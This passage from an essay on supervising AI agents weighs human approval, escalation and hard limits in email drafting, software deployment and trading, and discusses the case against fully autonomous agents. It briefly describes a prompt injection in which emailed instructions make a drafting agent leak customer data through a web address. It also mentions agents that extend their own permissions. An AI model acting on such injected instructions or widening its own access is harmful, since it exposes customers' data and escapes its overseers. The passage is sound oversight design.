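| Reversibility | Suits steps that nobody can undo | Suits reversible work with a few irreversible steps | Needs reversible actions or a firm cap on losses |
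| Overseer's expertise | Enough to judge each step | Enough to judge unusual cases at short notice | Enough to set the limits and check the results |
| Agents per person | One or two | Perhaps eight | Dozens or more |

The last row assumes that an agent takes 60 steps an hour and that checking each step takes 25 seconds. Checking two agents then takes 50 minutes of each hour. The figure of eight comes from the earlier example of a clerk who answers three escalations an hour from each agent.

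A car has one task, and its driver can't sensibly supervise the steering while leaving the brakes unattended. An agent's actions are much easier to separate, so a rule can assign each kind of action to a different column. This separation also makes remote assistance a good model, because an agent can usually finish or undo its current step before asking for help.

The commercial record of Level 3 is a reason for caution about escalation. The deployer must build a safe stop and pay somebody to be available, while a cheaper product with an "approve" button may look just as safe to a customer. But an agent's safe stop consists mostly of software and permissions, so it should cost far less than a second set of brakes. Escalation therefore has a better chance of paying for itself in office work than it had in BMW's cars.

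### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, 2025) argues mainly that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. It particularly warns against agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

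One objection is that human control can be nominal. Mitchell and Ghosh make a similar point in their 2026 paper with Passi on how agents push people out of the loop. They would presumably answer that this is a reason to improve oversight rather than give it up. That answer is convincing when people have time to think, as they did in 1980, but less so when the harm happens within a second.

The position also covers less than its title suggests. The invoice agent could pay small bills unattended without being fully autonomous in this sense, because the bank enforces the agent's limits and the agent can't change them. The objection is strongest for an agent that can extend its own permissions or start new programs freely. Nobody can list in advance what such an agent might do, prepare a safe stop for it, or say how much it could lose. A rule-maker could reasonably prohibit such agents and still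 allow others to work unattended within limits they can't change.

### Drafting email

A sales manager uses an agent to write replies to customers. Drafting a reply harms nobody, but sending it is hard to undo. The manager knows the customers and is the right person to check the replies. Checking 20 emails a day at 30 seconds each takes 10 minutes. So the agent should draft unattended, and the manager should approve each email before it goes out.

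Drafting is harmless only if the agent can't send information out some other way. An attacker might email it instructions to open a web address that contains a customer's details, which would pass those details to the site's owner. So the agent shouldn't have unrestricted web access while it drafts.

A customer service department that sends 2,000 replies a day can't work like this, since checking them all would take almost 17 hours. It could let the agent answer questions about opening hours unattended and have it escalate complaints and refund requests to a clerk. If those make up 5% of the replies and take three minutes each, one clerk can handle them in five hours.

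### Changing production software

Suppose an agent maintains the software of an online shop and makes 40 changes a day. An engineer who spent 15 minutes reviewing each one would need 10 hours a day, and would soon start to skim.

Most changes are reversible, so the shop can limit the damage instead. If a faulty change goes to every server and an engineer takes 20 minutes to reverse it, the shop loses about 333 orders. If the change goes to 1% of the servers first and monitoring software reverses it after two minutes, the expected loss is a third of an order. For these changes, unattended operation is safer than waiting for the engineer to notice a fault.

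The monitoring software catches only problems that affect what it measures. A change that makes the software charge the wrong sales tax would cause no error messages and could go unnoticed for weeks, so an engineer should still review a sample of changes. Some changes also need a person's approval before the agent makes them. Deleting a column from the customer database is irreversible without a backup, and a change to controls that many services share can spread faster than a gradual release can contain it. The agent should escalate both kinds of change to someone who knows the system well enough to reject a bad one.

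### Trading

An agent that buys and sells shares within seconds leaves no time for a human to respond. Suppose a faulty strategy loses $2,000 a second. An overseer who needs one minute to read an alert and press stop would halt it after it had lost $120,000. If the broker's software blocks new trades once the day's losses reach $10,000, the block would take effect after five seconds.

That limit doesn't cover shares the agent already holds. If the agent has $200,000 invested when the market closes and the price opens 10% lower the next morning, it loses $20,000 before any software can sell. The firm therefore also needs a limit on the size of the position, and an experienced trader should set both limits before the agent starts. An overseer can review the trades each evening and lower the limits.

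A pension fund that adjusts its investments once a month is also trading, but it can wait a day for an answer. Its agent should prepare the orders and have a person approve them. A single rule for all trading agents would be too strict for one of these firms or too lax for the other, so the rules should depend on how quickly losses can build up.
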